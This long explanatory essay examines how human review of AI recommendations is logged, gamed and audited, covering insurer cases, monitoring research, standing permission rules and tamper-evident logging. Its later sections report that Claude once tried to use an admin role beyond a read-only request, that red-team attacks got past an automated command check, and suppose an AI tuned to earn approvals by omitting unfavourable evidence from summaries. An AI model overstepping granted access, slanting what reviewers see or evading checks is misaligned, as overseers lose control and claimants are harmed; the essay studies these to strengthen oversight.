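Scrutiny can also push people to follow a recommendation. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied American judges who set bail with the help of an algorithm and faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant, but they returned to normal soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct barely changed, so the extra scrutiny apparently didn't lead to better use of the algorithm.

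Newspapers may report it when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but the mistake of detaining someone harmless will probably never be discovered. Following a recommendation to detain therefore protects the judge in two ways, because the outcome stays hidden and some of the blame falls on the algorithm. Almog notes that this study is limited because an election changes judges' incentives as well as how closely people watch them.

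Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that a recommendation can make leniency safer too. Bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases and not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright's explanation is that judges have less to fear from a mistake if the algorithm advised it. (Doctors would have a similar reason to agree with an AI system if jurors punished them for disagreeing with it.)

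When observed, Almog's freelancers relied less on the AI, while the judges relied more on it. The freelancers worried about seeming to lack confidence, and the judges presumably worried about a release that went wrong. To predict how logging will affect approval rates, an office needs to know which criticism its reviewers fear. Overrides will probably rise if reviewers are usually criticised for simply following the AI, and fall if they are usually criticised for ignoring it.

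### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The best natural test of Prat's theory comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Its staff taped meetings to help them write the minutes, and many members didn't realise that transcripts survived. In 1993, under pressure from Congress, the Federal Reserve acknowledged the transcripts and agreed to publish them after five years, so members now knew that outsiders would eventually read what they said.

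Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat compared the meetings before and after this change in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (2018). They used software to identify the topics of each speech. Since other things changed after 1993, they looked at whether newer members' behavior changed more than that of experienced members, on the theory that newer members had more of a reputation to build.

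The study found both effects that the theory predicts. Newer members seemed to prepare better, covering more topics and citing more figures when they discussed the economy, which is the discipline effect. They also took less part in the back-and-forth when the committee discussed what to do, which is the conformity effect. The study measured members' influence by whether others later took up the topics they had raised. Newer members gained influence by this measure, which suggests that the benefit of discipline outweighed the harm of conformity.

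This is fairly good news for logging, but the researchers measured what members said, and more influential speeches may not lead to better decisions on interest rates. Hughes notes that many people, including the former chairman Alan Greenspan, thought greater transparency was a step in the wrong direction.

The transcripts are also only loosely comparable to a decision log. A transcript contains arguments, so a member could show that she had prepared. R-112 cannot show this in an entry that says "approved". A log that records only decisions leaves little room for the discipline effect and plenty for conformity. It would be more like the transcripts if reviewers also wrote down a reason before deciding.

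### Reasons that outsiders can accept

Requiring written reasons creates another problem. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Transparency Is Surveillance* that experts often have good reasons that non-experts can't recognise as good. Experts who must justify themselves to the public may therefore invent reasons to give it, a danger Nguyen takes from the philosopher Onora O'Neill. They may instead start to act only on reasons the public will accept, which Nguyen considers more serious because it changes what experts do.

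A reviewer with 20 years' experience might notice that the wording of the employer's statement about the warehouse worker resembles statements she has seen from employers who push people out and call it resignation. She can't point to a rule or a particular sentence to support her suspicion. Writing "the statement felt wrong" in the log would invite questions from an auditor that "followed the recommendation" would not, so she approves the refusal. She hasn't lied or tried to game the log, but it has made it harder for her to use her experience.

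Nguyen accepts that transparency exposes corruption and bias, but argues that it also causes some loss of expertise. The best reply is that outsiders, and sometimes the experts themselves, can't tell an expert's hunch from a prejudice. A reviewer who has a bad feeling about certain employers may also have one about certain surnames. The claimant has a right to know why the office refused her, and she can't challenge the decision if the only reason given is "experience".

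This reply seems right for the decision itself, particularly a refusal, but weaker for the steps before it. The office could let reviewers hold a case, ring the employer or ask a colleague to look without giving a written reason, and require one only for the final decision. The hunch would then lead to evidence that an outsider can assess. The office could also have experienced reviewers ask the questions, since Lerner and Tetlock's conditions include a well-informed audience. Over time, it could check whether a reviewer's hunches tended to be right.

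Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla write in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that greater accountability often leads to more effort and better decisions, but that trying to anticipate a third party's preferences can make some decisions worse. They therefore expect company managers to treat an algorithm's advice differently when they must report to others than when they are running their own operations.

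### What monitoring does to workers

Research on electronic monitoring at work gives little support for the idea that logging alone makes reviewers try harder when nobody asks them about their decisions. Ravid and colleagues combined 94 samples with more than 23,000 workers in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (2023). The correlation between monitoring and performance was effectively zero (−0.01), and monitoring was associated with slightly more stress (0.11). Workers had better attitudes when employers were open about the monitoring and made it less invasive.

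Siegel, König and Lazar reached almost the same figures in a 2022 meta-analysis. They also found slightly lower job satisfaction and slightly more counterproductive behaviour among monitored workers. The two analyses draw on much of the same research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

An average effect of zero can also reflect gains in some workplaces and losses in others. Much of this research concerns routine work, where performance may mean output or speed, and catching an AI system's mistakes is a different skill. Still, anyone who claims that a silent log will improve review has to explain why reviewers would be an exception to the average result.

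The daily questions in the second office would also take time. If three reviewers each spend ten minutes a day discussing one case with a colleague, that takes about 20 hours a month, counting both people's time, or more than 4% of the office's 450 reviewer hours. The reviewers would know better what to read, but unless the office hired someone or sent fewer cases to human review, they would have even less than 2.7 minutes for each case.

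## How do people game a log without altering it?

People can game a decision log by working in ways that make reviews look better in the log than they were. The entries are still authentic, since the named reviewer did click "approve" at the recorded time. Reviewers, managers and software designers can all game a log this way. Some mean to mislead, while others only want to clear a queue, cut costs or avoid interruptions.

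### Signing in batches

Batch sign-off means approving many recommendations with one action. The best-known case is Cigna, a US health insurer whose doctors refused more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported this in 2023, using internal records and interviews with former staff.

Cigna's system, called PxDx (for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), used a list of the tests and treatments the company accepted for particular illnesses. If a claim didn't match the list, the software marked it for refusal, and one of Cigna's medical directors signed the refusal. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds, but former employees said the directors saw no patient records. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to process 50 claims.

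At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals would take 100 hours. Former executives said that a proper refusal, with a nurse's screening and a doctor's review, could cost a few hundred dollars, so it had made more sense to pay claims for cheap tests. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. It estimated that it would refuse more than 17,800 extra claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. If a proper review cost more than that, Cigna could save money only by skipping it.

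Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, received one of these refusals for a $350 blood test that had confirmed he lacked vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer found the test justified, and Cigna paid. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx refusal, so appeals would not reveal most mistakes.

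Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after treatment and so denied nobody care. PxDx may well have approved many claims automatically, and ProPublica couldn't establish how many. But Cigna didn't explain how a doctor could examine a claim in 1.2 seconds, and it declined to answer detailed questions about the figures.

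Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge let part of the case proceed but dismissed the claims for denied benefits, with permission to amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). He also accepted that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had refused their treatment, as InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports. Patients may struggle to tell which process produced a refusal, because a letter like van Terheyden's gives only a medical reason and a doctor's signature.

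Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). On 30 October, the plaintiffs asked the court to approve a class of 3 million members (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). The court has not yet decided whether the sign-offs were lawful, and the trial is currently scheduled for November 2027.

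Batches of decisions are easy to spot if the log stores times to the second. Dozens of decisions share a timestamp or follow each other faster than anyone could read a page, and the list of opened documents is empty. If the log stores only dates, a batch looks the same as decisions made throughout the day.

An insurer could remove the batch button and make doctors open every file. At five minutes a claim, Cigna's 300,000 refusals would have taken 25,000 hours, or 83 doctors working full-time for two months. Logging such refusals as automated, without a doctor's name, would be much cheaper. The insurer would then have to defend its list openly, and where the law requires a doctor's review, it would have to pay for one or stop refusing claims this way.

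### Targets for agreeing with the algorithm

Managers can keep disagreement out of a log by making it bad for people's careers. NaviHealth, owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, manages nursing-home care for Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run version of America's public insurance for older people. Its algorithm, nH Predict, compares each patient with similar people in a database of six million and predicts how long the patient will need to stay. A case manager collects the records and either asks for more time or recommends ending payment. One of the company's doctors then decides.

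Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, obtained internal documents showing that case managers had to keep their patients' stays within 3% of the algorithm's predicted length in 2022 and within 1% in 2023. Former employees said missing this target could lead to discipline or dismissal. One said she lost her job for missing her performance goals, including this one, and for filing documents late.

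NaviHealth applied the target to a case manager's patients as a group. If the algorithm predicted 100 days for ten patients, they could stay 101 days between them. Suppose one of them catches pneumonia and needs six extra days. The other nine must then leave a total of five days early. The 2023 figure also included patients who soon went back to hospital, so someone readmitted after three of her predicted 15 days would apparently have given the case manager 12 days to spare. (The 2022 document didn't mention these short stays, so the target may have tightened by less than the percentages suggest.)

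Former case managers said that most of their requests for extra days failed, and that they sometimes didn't dare to ask. When a case manager doesn't ask, the log contains no disagreement. The entry contains a recommendation to end payment and a doctor's agreement, which looks like two professionals independently reaching the same view. In 2021, when staff complained that one doctor kept overturning their recommendations for more care, a supervisor told them the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing".

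UnitedHealth says naviHealth neither uses the tool to deny care nor gives staff incentives to do so. It says medical directors make adverse decisions using Medicare's criteria, the target is one of several performance measures, and supervisors would look into the reasons if a case manager missed it. Even if all of this is true, the log could still mislead. A doctor may faithfully apply Medicare's rules to a case in which nobody argued for a longer stay because the case manager was worried about her numbers.

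If case managers are working to such a target, stays should bunch more tightly around the predicted date than they did before the target was set. The comparison with the earlier period is needed because accurate predictions would also keep stays close to the predicted date. Ross and Herman also report that naviHealth told staff to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the exact day predicted. Reviews would then cluster just before that date.

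The company could ask case managers to estimate each stay before they see the prediction, and leave agreement with the algorithm out of their appraisals. It would lose a way of controlling costs, which matters because some nursing homes have kept patients too long for the money. The estimates would also take time. One case manager had 27 patients, and in one recent week she had 40.

### The lawsuit over naviHealth

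The families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in Minnesota in November 2023. UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that the suit "has no merit". The surviving claims are for breach of contract and of the implied duty of good faith. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), these claims concern whether UnitedHealth followed plan documents stating that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions.

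UnitedHealth objected that some of the plaintiffs' requests rested on the "faulty premise" that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The court left that question for later. It ordered the company to hand over documents on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators and medical directors, going back to November 2017, and on how its AI Review Board oversaw nH Predict. An investigator would need such documents because the decision log doesn't show what happened to staff who disagreed with nH Predict.

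The order also cites a Senate report, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for claims of this kind more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Wrongful refusals could explain the increase, but so could cutting waste. The "90% error rate" often quoted from the complaint doesn't show which explanation is right. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, this is the alleged share of appealed denials that patients got reversed, and only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, patients would have appealed about 20 of every 10,000 denials and won 18, leaving 9,980 denials untested.

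Magistrate Judge Elkins gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to seek approval for a class action and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). In August 2026 the plaintiffs were also opposing UnitedHealth's attempt to add a defence more than a year after the deadline, according to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026).

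### Goodhart's law and token overrides

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". An approval rate is already weak evidence about review, and it becomes weaker when reviewers have to hit a target rate.

In the benefits office with the good system and careful reviewers, 300 of 10,000 recommendations are wrong. Suppose head office worries about rubber-stamping and orders reviewers to reject at least 5%. Even if they find every error, they must also reject 200 correct recommendations to reach 500. In the office with the poor system, 1,500 recommendations are wrong. If head office there wants consistency and caps overrides at 2%, reviewers can reject only 200, so at least 1,300 errors get through however carefully they read.

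In general, let N be the number of recommendations and p the share that are wrong. With a minimum override rate m or a maximum M:

false overrides ≥ N(m − p)

missed errors ≥ N(p − M)

A minimum override rate below p and a maximum above it don't force reviewers to make mistakes. But the office doesn't know p, and any software update can change it. An organisation can also discourage overrides without setting a formal maximum, as naviHealth seems to have done with its target. A form that asks for an explanation only when someone rejects a recommendation, like the Home Office's for IPIC, also discourages overrides.

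Reviewers who must log a minimum number of overrides will probably look for ones that cause them no trouble. R-112 could override a refusal because the letter misspells the employer's name, correct the spelling and refuse the claim again. This token override makes her look independent but doesn't help the claimant. The signs of token overrides are that they leave the outcome unchanged, pile up at the end of the month or stop once a reviewer reaches the quota.

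The office could count only overrides that change the outcome, and have a colleague decide a sample of those cases from scratch. Thirty cases a month at ten minutes each would take five hours. The office should also drop the quota. The manager would lose a figure that is easy to report to head office, but planting cases with known answers in the queue would give her a better one.

### Stock and AI-drafted reasons

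Reviewers who must give a reason can do so most quickly with a sentence that fits every case. A hospital employee who arranges rehabilitation told Ross and Herman that she always got the same "canned response", that the patient could manage with a lower level of care. NaviHealth also gave its case managers prepared arguments in a training document. If a nurse objected that a patient wasn't safe to leave, the case manager was to cite the algorithm's comparison with similar patients and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" The company said the document was not absolute and was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay.

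Stock wording doesn't prove that a review was careless, because hundreds of claims may fail under the same rule, and explaining that rule consistently is fairer to claimants. An auditor can count identical reasons, then read the files behind the most common ones to check whether the reason given is specific to the claim. "Resigned, no good cause", for example, would fit anyone who had resigned.

This count doesn't work on AI-drafted reasons because a language model can word each one differently. A detail from the file also becomes much weaker evidence that the reviewer read the file. Software with access to it could draft "doctor's letter advises lighter duties, not resignation", and R-112 could sign that without opening the file. Her entry would then look more careful than that of a colleague who read the letter and typed four words.

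To detect this, the office needs to save the draft alongside the final text and compare both with the list of opened documents. If R-112 accepts nearly every draft unchanged and rarely opens the cited letters, the reasons aren't hers, even if the drafts are excellent.

The office could also ask her for a short reason of her own before showing her the draft. If it does this only for recommended refusals, and there are 2,000 of those a month, it takes about 17 hours a month at 30 seconds each, which uses up some of the time the drafting tool was supposed to save.

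### Idle time and hard cases

An auditor who flags quick decisions gives reviewers a reason to look slow. R-112 can open a case, answer email for four minutes and then approve the case. Or she can open 12 cases, take a 20-minute lunch and approve them all when she gets back. If the software adds up how long each case was open, it will record four hours of review.

Overlapping sessions reveal padded review times, as does a day with more review time than working hours. If the office sets a two-minute minimum, padded times will tend to cluster just above it, whatever the length of the file. The software can easily count overlapping minutes once and stop the clock when the reviewer switches to another window. Tracking her mouse and scrolling would catch more padding but would be far more intrusive, and she could scroll without reading.

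A minimum time can also harm honest reviewers by leaving them less time for hard cases. Suppose 8,000 of the office's 10,000 cases are easy and take a minute each. The three reviewers then have 9.5 minutes for each of the 2,000 hard cases. With a two-minute minimum, the easy cases take twice as long and only 5.5 minutes remain for each hard one.

Reviewers can also improve their figures by passing difficult cases to colleagues. Suppose R-112 and a colleague each get 1,000 cases, 100 of them hard, and each makes mistakes in 1% of easy cases and 20% of hard ones. The table shows what happens if R-112 sends all her hard cases to the colleague.

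| | R-112 | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate if each keeps her own cases | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Cases decided after the transfer | 900 | 1,100 |
| Errors after the transfer | 9 | 49 |
| Error rate after the transfer | 1.0% | 4.5% |

The office makes 58 mistakes either way, but R-112 now looks more than four times as accurate. She could get a similar effect by sending hard cases back for "missing documents" until someone else picks them up. An auditor would need records of the original assignments and every transfer to detect this, because the final entries name only the person who decided each case.

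The office could assign cases at random and count each one in the record of the first reviewer who opens it. Reviewers would then have less reason to pass cases on, even when they should, such as when a colleague better understands a medical resignation. Comparing reviewers only on cases of similar difficulty avoids this problem, but someone has to grade each case's difficulty before anyone decides it.

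An organisation can game a log by choosing which categories of work go to a person for sign-off. Before Cigna put a nerve test on its PxDx list, it paid every claim for the test without looking at the file. Afterwards, it sent claims that didn't match the list to a medical director for sign-off. According to former employees, no doctor read the file under either arrangement, but the second one produced refusals with a doctor's name on them.

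### Decisions that leave the log

Sometimes people stop making individual decisions and instead write standing rules, such as those that let Claude Code run some commands without asking. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer, by June 2026. About 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed anything run through a programming language such as Python, which Anthropic considers much the same in practice as allowing every command. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

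These users probably aren't trying to deceive anyone. They want to get on with their work, and approving the same harmless command repeatedly is tedious. But writing one rule can replace thousands of later decisions, and a log of answered prompts won't include any of the decisions it replaced.

Standing rules can make the remaining reviews look more careful. Suppose the benefits office stops sending reviewers 5,000 routine cases that they had always approved. Reviewers still override 300 of the other 5,000, so the approval rate falls from 97% to 94%. A regulator might conclude that reviewers have become more vigilant. If the rule covered all resignations, the office would send the warehouse claimant's refusal without a reviewer's entry in the log.

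An auditor can find actions that bypassed review by comparing the number of actions with the number of logged decisions. If the office sent 10,000 letters and logged 5,000 decisions, something other than a reviewer authorised the rest. The software should record every action taken under a standing rule and who wrote the rule, and rules should expire unless renewed.

When rules expire, people get more prompts and may give less attention to each. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Forcing every decision back into the log could therefore make the log more complete but the reviews worse.

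Anthropic addresses this by setting aside the broadest rules and having an automated check screen the commands. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same experiment. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary use. The company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### When the AI system writes the request

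In many offices the AI system also writes the summary that the reviewer relies on. TechTarget, a trade publisher, points out that a person may make the final decision after seeing only what the software selected, summarised or ranked. A careful, honest reviewer can then still approve a bad recommendation, because the request itself is slanted towards approval.

A log can be gamed without anyone intending it. Suppose the benefits office's supplier counts each reviewer approval as a success and keeps adjusting the system to get more. A version with better recommendations would score higher, but so would one whose summaries left out whatever makes reviewers hesitate. The supplier couldn't tell from the approval rate which of these had happened. Goodhart's law applies here too, except that the software, rather than the staff, adapts to the target.

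One warning sign would be that approvals rise after an update but independent checks find no fewer errors. The office could also compare a sample of summaries with the full files to see whether the omissions consistently favor one side. If the summaries omit doctors' letters more often than employers' statements, reviewers are seeing a weaker case than the claimant made.

The best countermeasure is evidence that doesn't depend on the AI system's account. The office's document store could list everything in the file and mark what the summary doesn't mention. The reviewer in the warehouse claimant's case would then have seen, beside the recommendation to refuse, that the summary left out the doctor's letter. If the AI system wrote the list instead, it could omit the letter there too.

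Anthropic's automated check for Claude Code uses some independent evidence. Before Claude sends code elsewhere, the check looks up whether the destination is public, private or trusted, since that could determine whether the action is routine or a leak. Before a command that might discard unsaved work, it looks at the current state of the files. In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. The check compared the role with the request and blocked the action.

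There is some evidence that such information helps. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, found attacks that got past the check, and Anthropic strengthened the check mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The attacks were synthetic and the checker was software, so a human reviewer might gain less.

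Human reviewers also have to look at the evidence. The paid testers had the dangerous command on the screen, and most of them approved it anyway. At the benefits office, scanning the document list for ten seconds per case would add about 28 hours a month across 10,000 cases. The office could save most of that time by showing the list only when the summary omits something, but reviewers might then take the absence of a warning as a reason to approve.

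## Can entries be altered or left out, and what does tamper-evidence prove?

People with enough access to a log can alter or delete its entries, and some decisions are never logged. A tamper-evident log is designed to make later changes detectable, such as an edit made after a claimant complains. It doesn't show whether an entry was true when it was written.

The table lists four points at which the record of the warehouse claim could go wrong.

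| Point of failure | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Before capture | A colleague approves the refusal from R-112's account | Personal logins that staff can't easily share |
| Between decision and storage | The software releases the refusal letter, then crashes before saving the entry | Saving the entry before releasing the letter |
| In storage | After the appeal, an administrator changes "documents opened: none" | A hash chain, with its latest hash held outside the office |
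| On disclosure | The office gives the claimant an extract without that field | A right to the whole entry, and proof that it matches the log |

The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, but the term "tamper-proof" doesn't appear in its article on logging, as Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* points out. A log that someone could have silently altered can still be useful as evidence, because an investigator can compare it with backups, emails and witnesses' accounts. The comparison takes work, though, and the office that keeps the log may also control the backups. The Help Net Security piece, whose author is developing a product that signs log entries, goes too far in arguing that such a log has no value as evidence.

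### A chain of three entries

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. With a good function, nobody can feasibly find two files that share a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces strings of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters.

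In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the previous entry's hash. SHA-256 is too laborious to calculate by hand, so the table uses a toy rule. Each decision becomes a four-digit number: 1 for approved or 2 for rejected, then the last three digits of the case number. The rule adds the previous hash (zero for the first entry), squares the total, divides by 9,973 and keeps the remainder as the new hash.

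| Entry | Number | Original hash | Hash if entry two becomes "rejected" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One: case 416, approved | 1416 | 483 | 483 |
| Two: case 417, approved | 1417 | 9747 | 2761 |
| Three: case 418, rejected | 2418 | 7851 | 4644 |

Suppose an administrator changes "approved" to "rejected" in case 417, the warehouse claim, so that R-112 seems to have spotted the bad recommendation. The entry's number is now 2417, and its hash should be 2761, but the log still has 9747. If the administrator corrects that hash, entry three's hash of 7851 no longer matches, because it depended on 9747. He then has to recalculate every later hash.

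With a computer, he can do this in moments. The rewritten chain is then perfectly consistent, and only someone who kept a copy of 7851 can tell that anything has changed. (The toy rule is also weak in another way, since it has only 4,987 possible results and a forger could soon find a different entry with the same hash. SHA-256 has about 10 to the power of 77.)

Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998) made this kind of rewriting harder. In their design, the logging machine shares a secret starting key with a trusted machine elsewhere. It authenticates each entry with the current key, then hashes that key to produce the next one and destroys the old one. An intruder who takes over on Thursday finds only the current key and can't work backwards to earlier ones, so he can't forge Wednesday's entries. The trusted machine still has the first key,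 so it can recalculate all the others and check the log.

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that an intruder who controls the machine can make it log whatever he wants from then on. Cryptography also can't stop him from deleting the log file, although the trusted machine will detect the loss the next time the two machines communicate. They say preventing deletion requires something like a write-once disk or a paper printout.

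Their design assumes that the logging machine can be trusted until someone breaks into it. But the benefits office runs its own log and may itself want to change it.

### Finding one entry in a million

Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) assumes that nobody trusts whoever keeps the log. The keeper must be able to prove to auditors that an entry is still there and that the record of past events hasn't changed. With a plain hash chain, proving that one event belonged to a log of 80 million could take 800 megabytes of data, whereas Crosby and Wallach's prototype needed about three kilobytes.

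A Merkle tree combines hashes in pairs until one remains. For a log of eight entries, the software first hashes each entry. It then combines the eight hashes in pairs to get four, combines the four to get two, and combines the two to get one, called the root. A change to any entry changes the root.

Suppose an auditor has the root and wants to check entry three. The office gives her the entry and three hashes: the hash of entry four, the combined hash of entries one and two, and the combined hash of entries five to eight. She hashes entry three, combines it with each of these in order, and compares the result with her root. If they match, she knows entry three is in the log without having read anyone else's case.

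Doubling the length of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A proof for a log of a million entries therefore needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256, because doubling a single entry 20 times gives 1,048,576. The benefits office would take more than eight years to produce a million entries.

A consistency proof shows that a newer log contains everything in an older one, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose the auditor noted the root when the log had four entries and now receives a new root for eight. The office gives her the combined hash of entries five to eight. If her old root and this hash combine to produce the new root, the first four entries haven't changed. Other log lengths take a few more steps, but the proof never needs more than 21 hashes for a million entries.

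The best-known use of these proofs is Certificate Transparency, a system for monitoring the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. An authority that wrongly issues a certificate for a bank's website could help a criminal impersonate the bank. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, describe public logs to which authorities submit the certificates they issue. The bank can check these logs for certificates it never requested, though the logs don't prevent an authority from issuing them. The specification credits Crosby and Wallach with essentially the same tree.

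The comparison with a decision log is imperfect. A bank knows which certificates it requested, so it can recognise a false entry. The warehouse claimant could recognise a wrong decision or a missing case, but she cannot tell whether R-112 opened her doctor's letter.

She also wouldn't want her case in a public log. The office could publish only hashes, but a hash doesn't hide much if the entry is easy to guess. Anyone who knew her case number could hash it with "approved" and with "rejected" and see which one matched. The office could prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it.

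Hashes can also help with deletion. Crosby and Wallach describe a way to remove old events under agreed rules while proving that nobody removed anything else. This could let the benefits office keep a permanent chain and still meet a duty to delete medical details.

### Why an outsider needs the latest hash

All these proofs compare the log with a root or hash that the auditor already has. If the only copy of that hash is on the office's server, the office can rewrite the log and the hash together, so it has to send the latest hash to someone it doesn't control, such as a state auditor. The message would be 32 bytes long and disclose nothing about any claimant.

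Ojewale and colleagues' logging library shows how easily a designer can leave this step out. It chains entries with SHA-256 from a fixed starting value, and stores human approvals in the same chain as technical events. They write that auditors can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or cut short the trail. But someone who can edit the file could recalculate the whole chain, or delete the last 50 entries and leave a shorter chain that passes the check. They do recommend signatures and outside timestamping services for stronger protection, but the outside copy seems essential for guarding against tampering by whoever keeps the log.

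How often the office lodges a hash also matters. If it lodges one every Friday afternoon, it can alter Monday's entries until then without contradicting anything the auditor holds. A daily hash would shorten that period to a day. The office could shorten it further for the claimant's entry by printing its hash on her refusal letter.

A dishonest office could still keep two logs, each consistent with itself, and show one to the state auditor and the other to claimants' lawyers. In Certificate Transparency, Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this problem and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party until other mechanisms address it. Crosby and Wallach propose that auditors compare the hashes they have received, or that the log's keeper publish them where everyone sees the same ones. Publishing is simpler, and a claimant could then check the hash on her letter against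 the public list.

Someone also has to check the log. Crosby and Wallach point out that if a log's keeper knows nobody will audit an entry, the keeper can alter it undetected, so the log isn't tamper-evident in practice. An auditor who files the daily hashes but never asks for a proof deters tampering only as long as the office thinks she might ask for one.

### Between the decision and the record

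The software can protect only the entries it has saved. Many programs respond to the user first and write the log in the background, because writing to a disk is slow. If the power fails in between, the decision has taken effect but its entry is lost, and the chain shows no gap because the entry was never added to it.

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, an August 2026 preprint by Beshane, measures the overhead of closing this gap. Beshane built a prototype that applies an automated rule to each request sent to an AI system and returns a signed receipt stating whether the record has reached permanent storage. The user chooses whether to wait for permanent storage or accept a receipt marked "not durable". The table gives the results for medium-length requests with four simultaneous workers on one Apple computer.

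| What the software does before it replies | Typical delay | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the rule, keeps no record | 0.001 milliseconds | 1.7 million |
| Signs a record but doesn't wait for the disk | 0.14 milliseconds | 27,193 |
| Waits until the disk has the record | 16 milliseconds | about 240 |

Waiting for the disk made the system more than 100 times slower. Adding workers didn't help, because they have to queue to give each record the next number in a single sequence. The typical delay was about 4 milliseconds with one worker and 32 with eight.

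This delay matters for a service that handles thousands of requests a second, but hardly at all for human review. At 16 milliseconds each, the benefits office's 10,000 monthly decisions would add less than three minutes of waiting a month, so there is little excuse for sending a refusal before its entry is safely stored.

The prototype also stops if it fails to write a record. If it carried on, it would leave a gap in the numbering that someone would later have to explain. In an office that copied this design, a broken disk would stop all decisions until someone repaired it. The office could make an exception for urgent payments and log them on paper.

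Whoever holds the receipt can also challenge the operator to produce the matching record. If the office gave the warehouse claimant a receipt in May, it couldn't plausibly say in August that no entry existed.

Beshane is unusually candid, but the evidence is narrow. An earlier paper on the same system had reported performance that its released software didn't reproduce, and Beshane rebuilt the system around claims that could be tested. The new results come from one independent author and one machine, with a simple text-matching rule. "Permanent" means only that the computer reported a successful write. A fire could destroy the disk, and someone who controls the machine could restore an older copy of the whole directory without this design detecting it.

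### What the mathematics can't show

A valid proof shows that an entry hasn't changed since someone outside the office received its hash, but not that the entry was true when the software wrote it. If R-112 types a reason at 16.50 that had nothing to do with her decision at 10.43, the chain will preserve that reason unchanged. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious user can insert garbage, and promise only that nobody can later hide or change it undetected.

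The mathematics also can't prove that the named person made the decision. Beshane's prototype records whatever user identity, model identity and time the calling program supplies, without verifying them. The office could give each reviewer a smart card that signs her decisions. A forger would then need her card and PIN, but if she leaves the card unlocked in the reader at lunch, someone else can still approve cases in her name.

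A proof also cannot show that every decision was recorded. If entries are numbered, an auditor can notice a gap, but a decision that bypassed the logging software never received a number. The auditor would again have to compare the log with the number of letters sent to find it. Beshane also excludes requests that go around the guarded program, and concedes that the holder of the signing key could drop recent records before the system seals them into a signed batch.

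The technique is still useful despite these limits, because it takes few resources and rules out one specific excuse and one specific fraud. But a court or manager may take "cryptographically verified" to mean "correct". Something close to this happened in the Post Office scandal.

### Horizon

Horizon is the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to British post office branches from around 1999. Sub-postmasters, who ran the branches under contract, had to make up any shortfall between Horizon's figures and the money in the till. When they couldn't explain a shortfall, the Post Office often demanded the money or prosecuted them for theft or false accounting. Horizon involved no AI recommendations, but the Post Office relied on its records to establish what a person had done, as an office does with a decision log.

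One of them was Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington. He rang the helpline repeatedly about shortfalls he couldn't explain. The Post Office sued him, and in 2007 a judge ordered him to pay back about £26,000. He also had to pay the Post Office's legal costs of £321,000, which bankrupted him.

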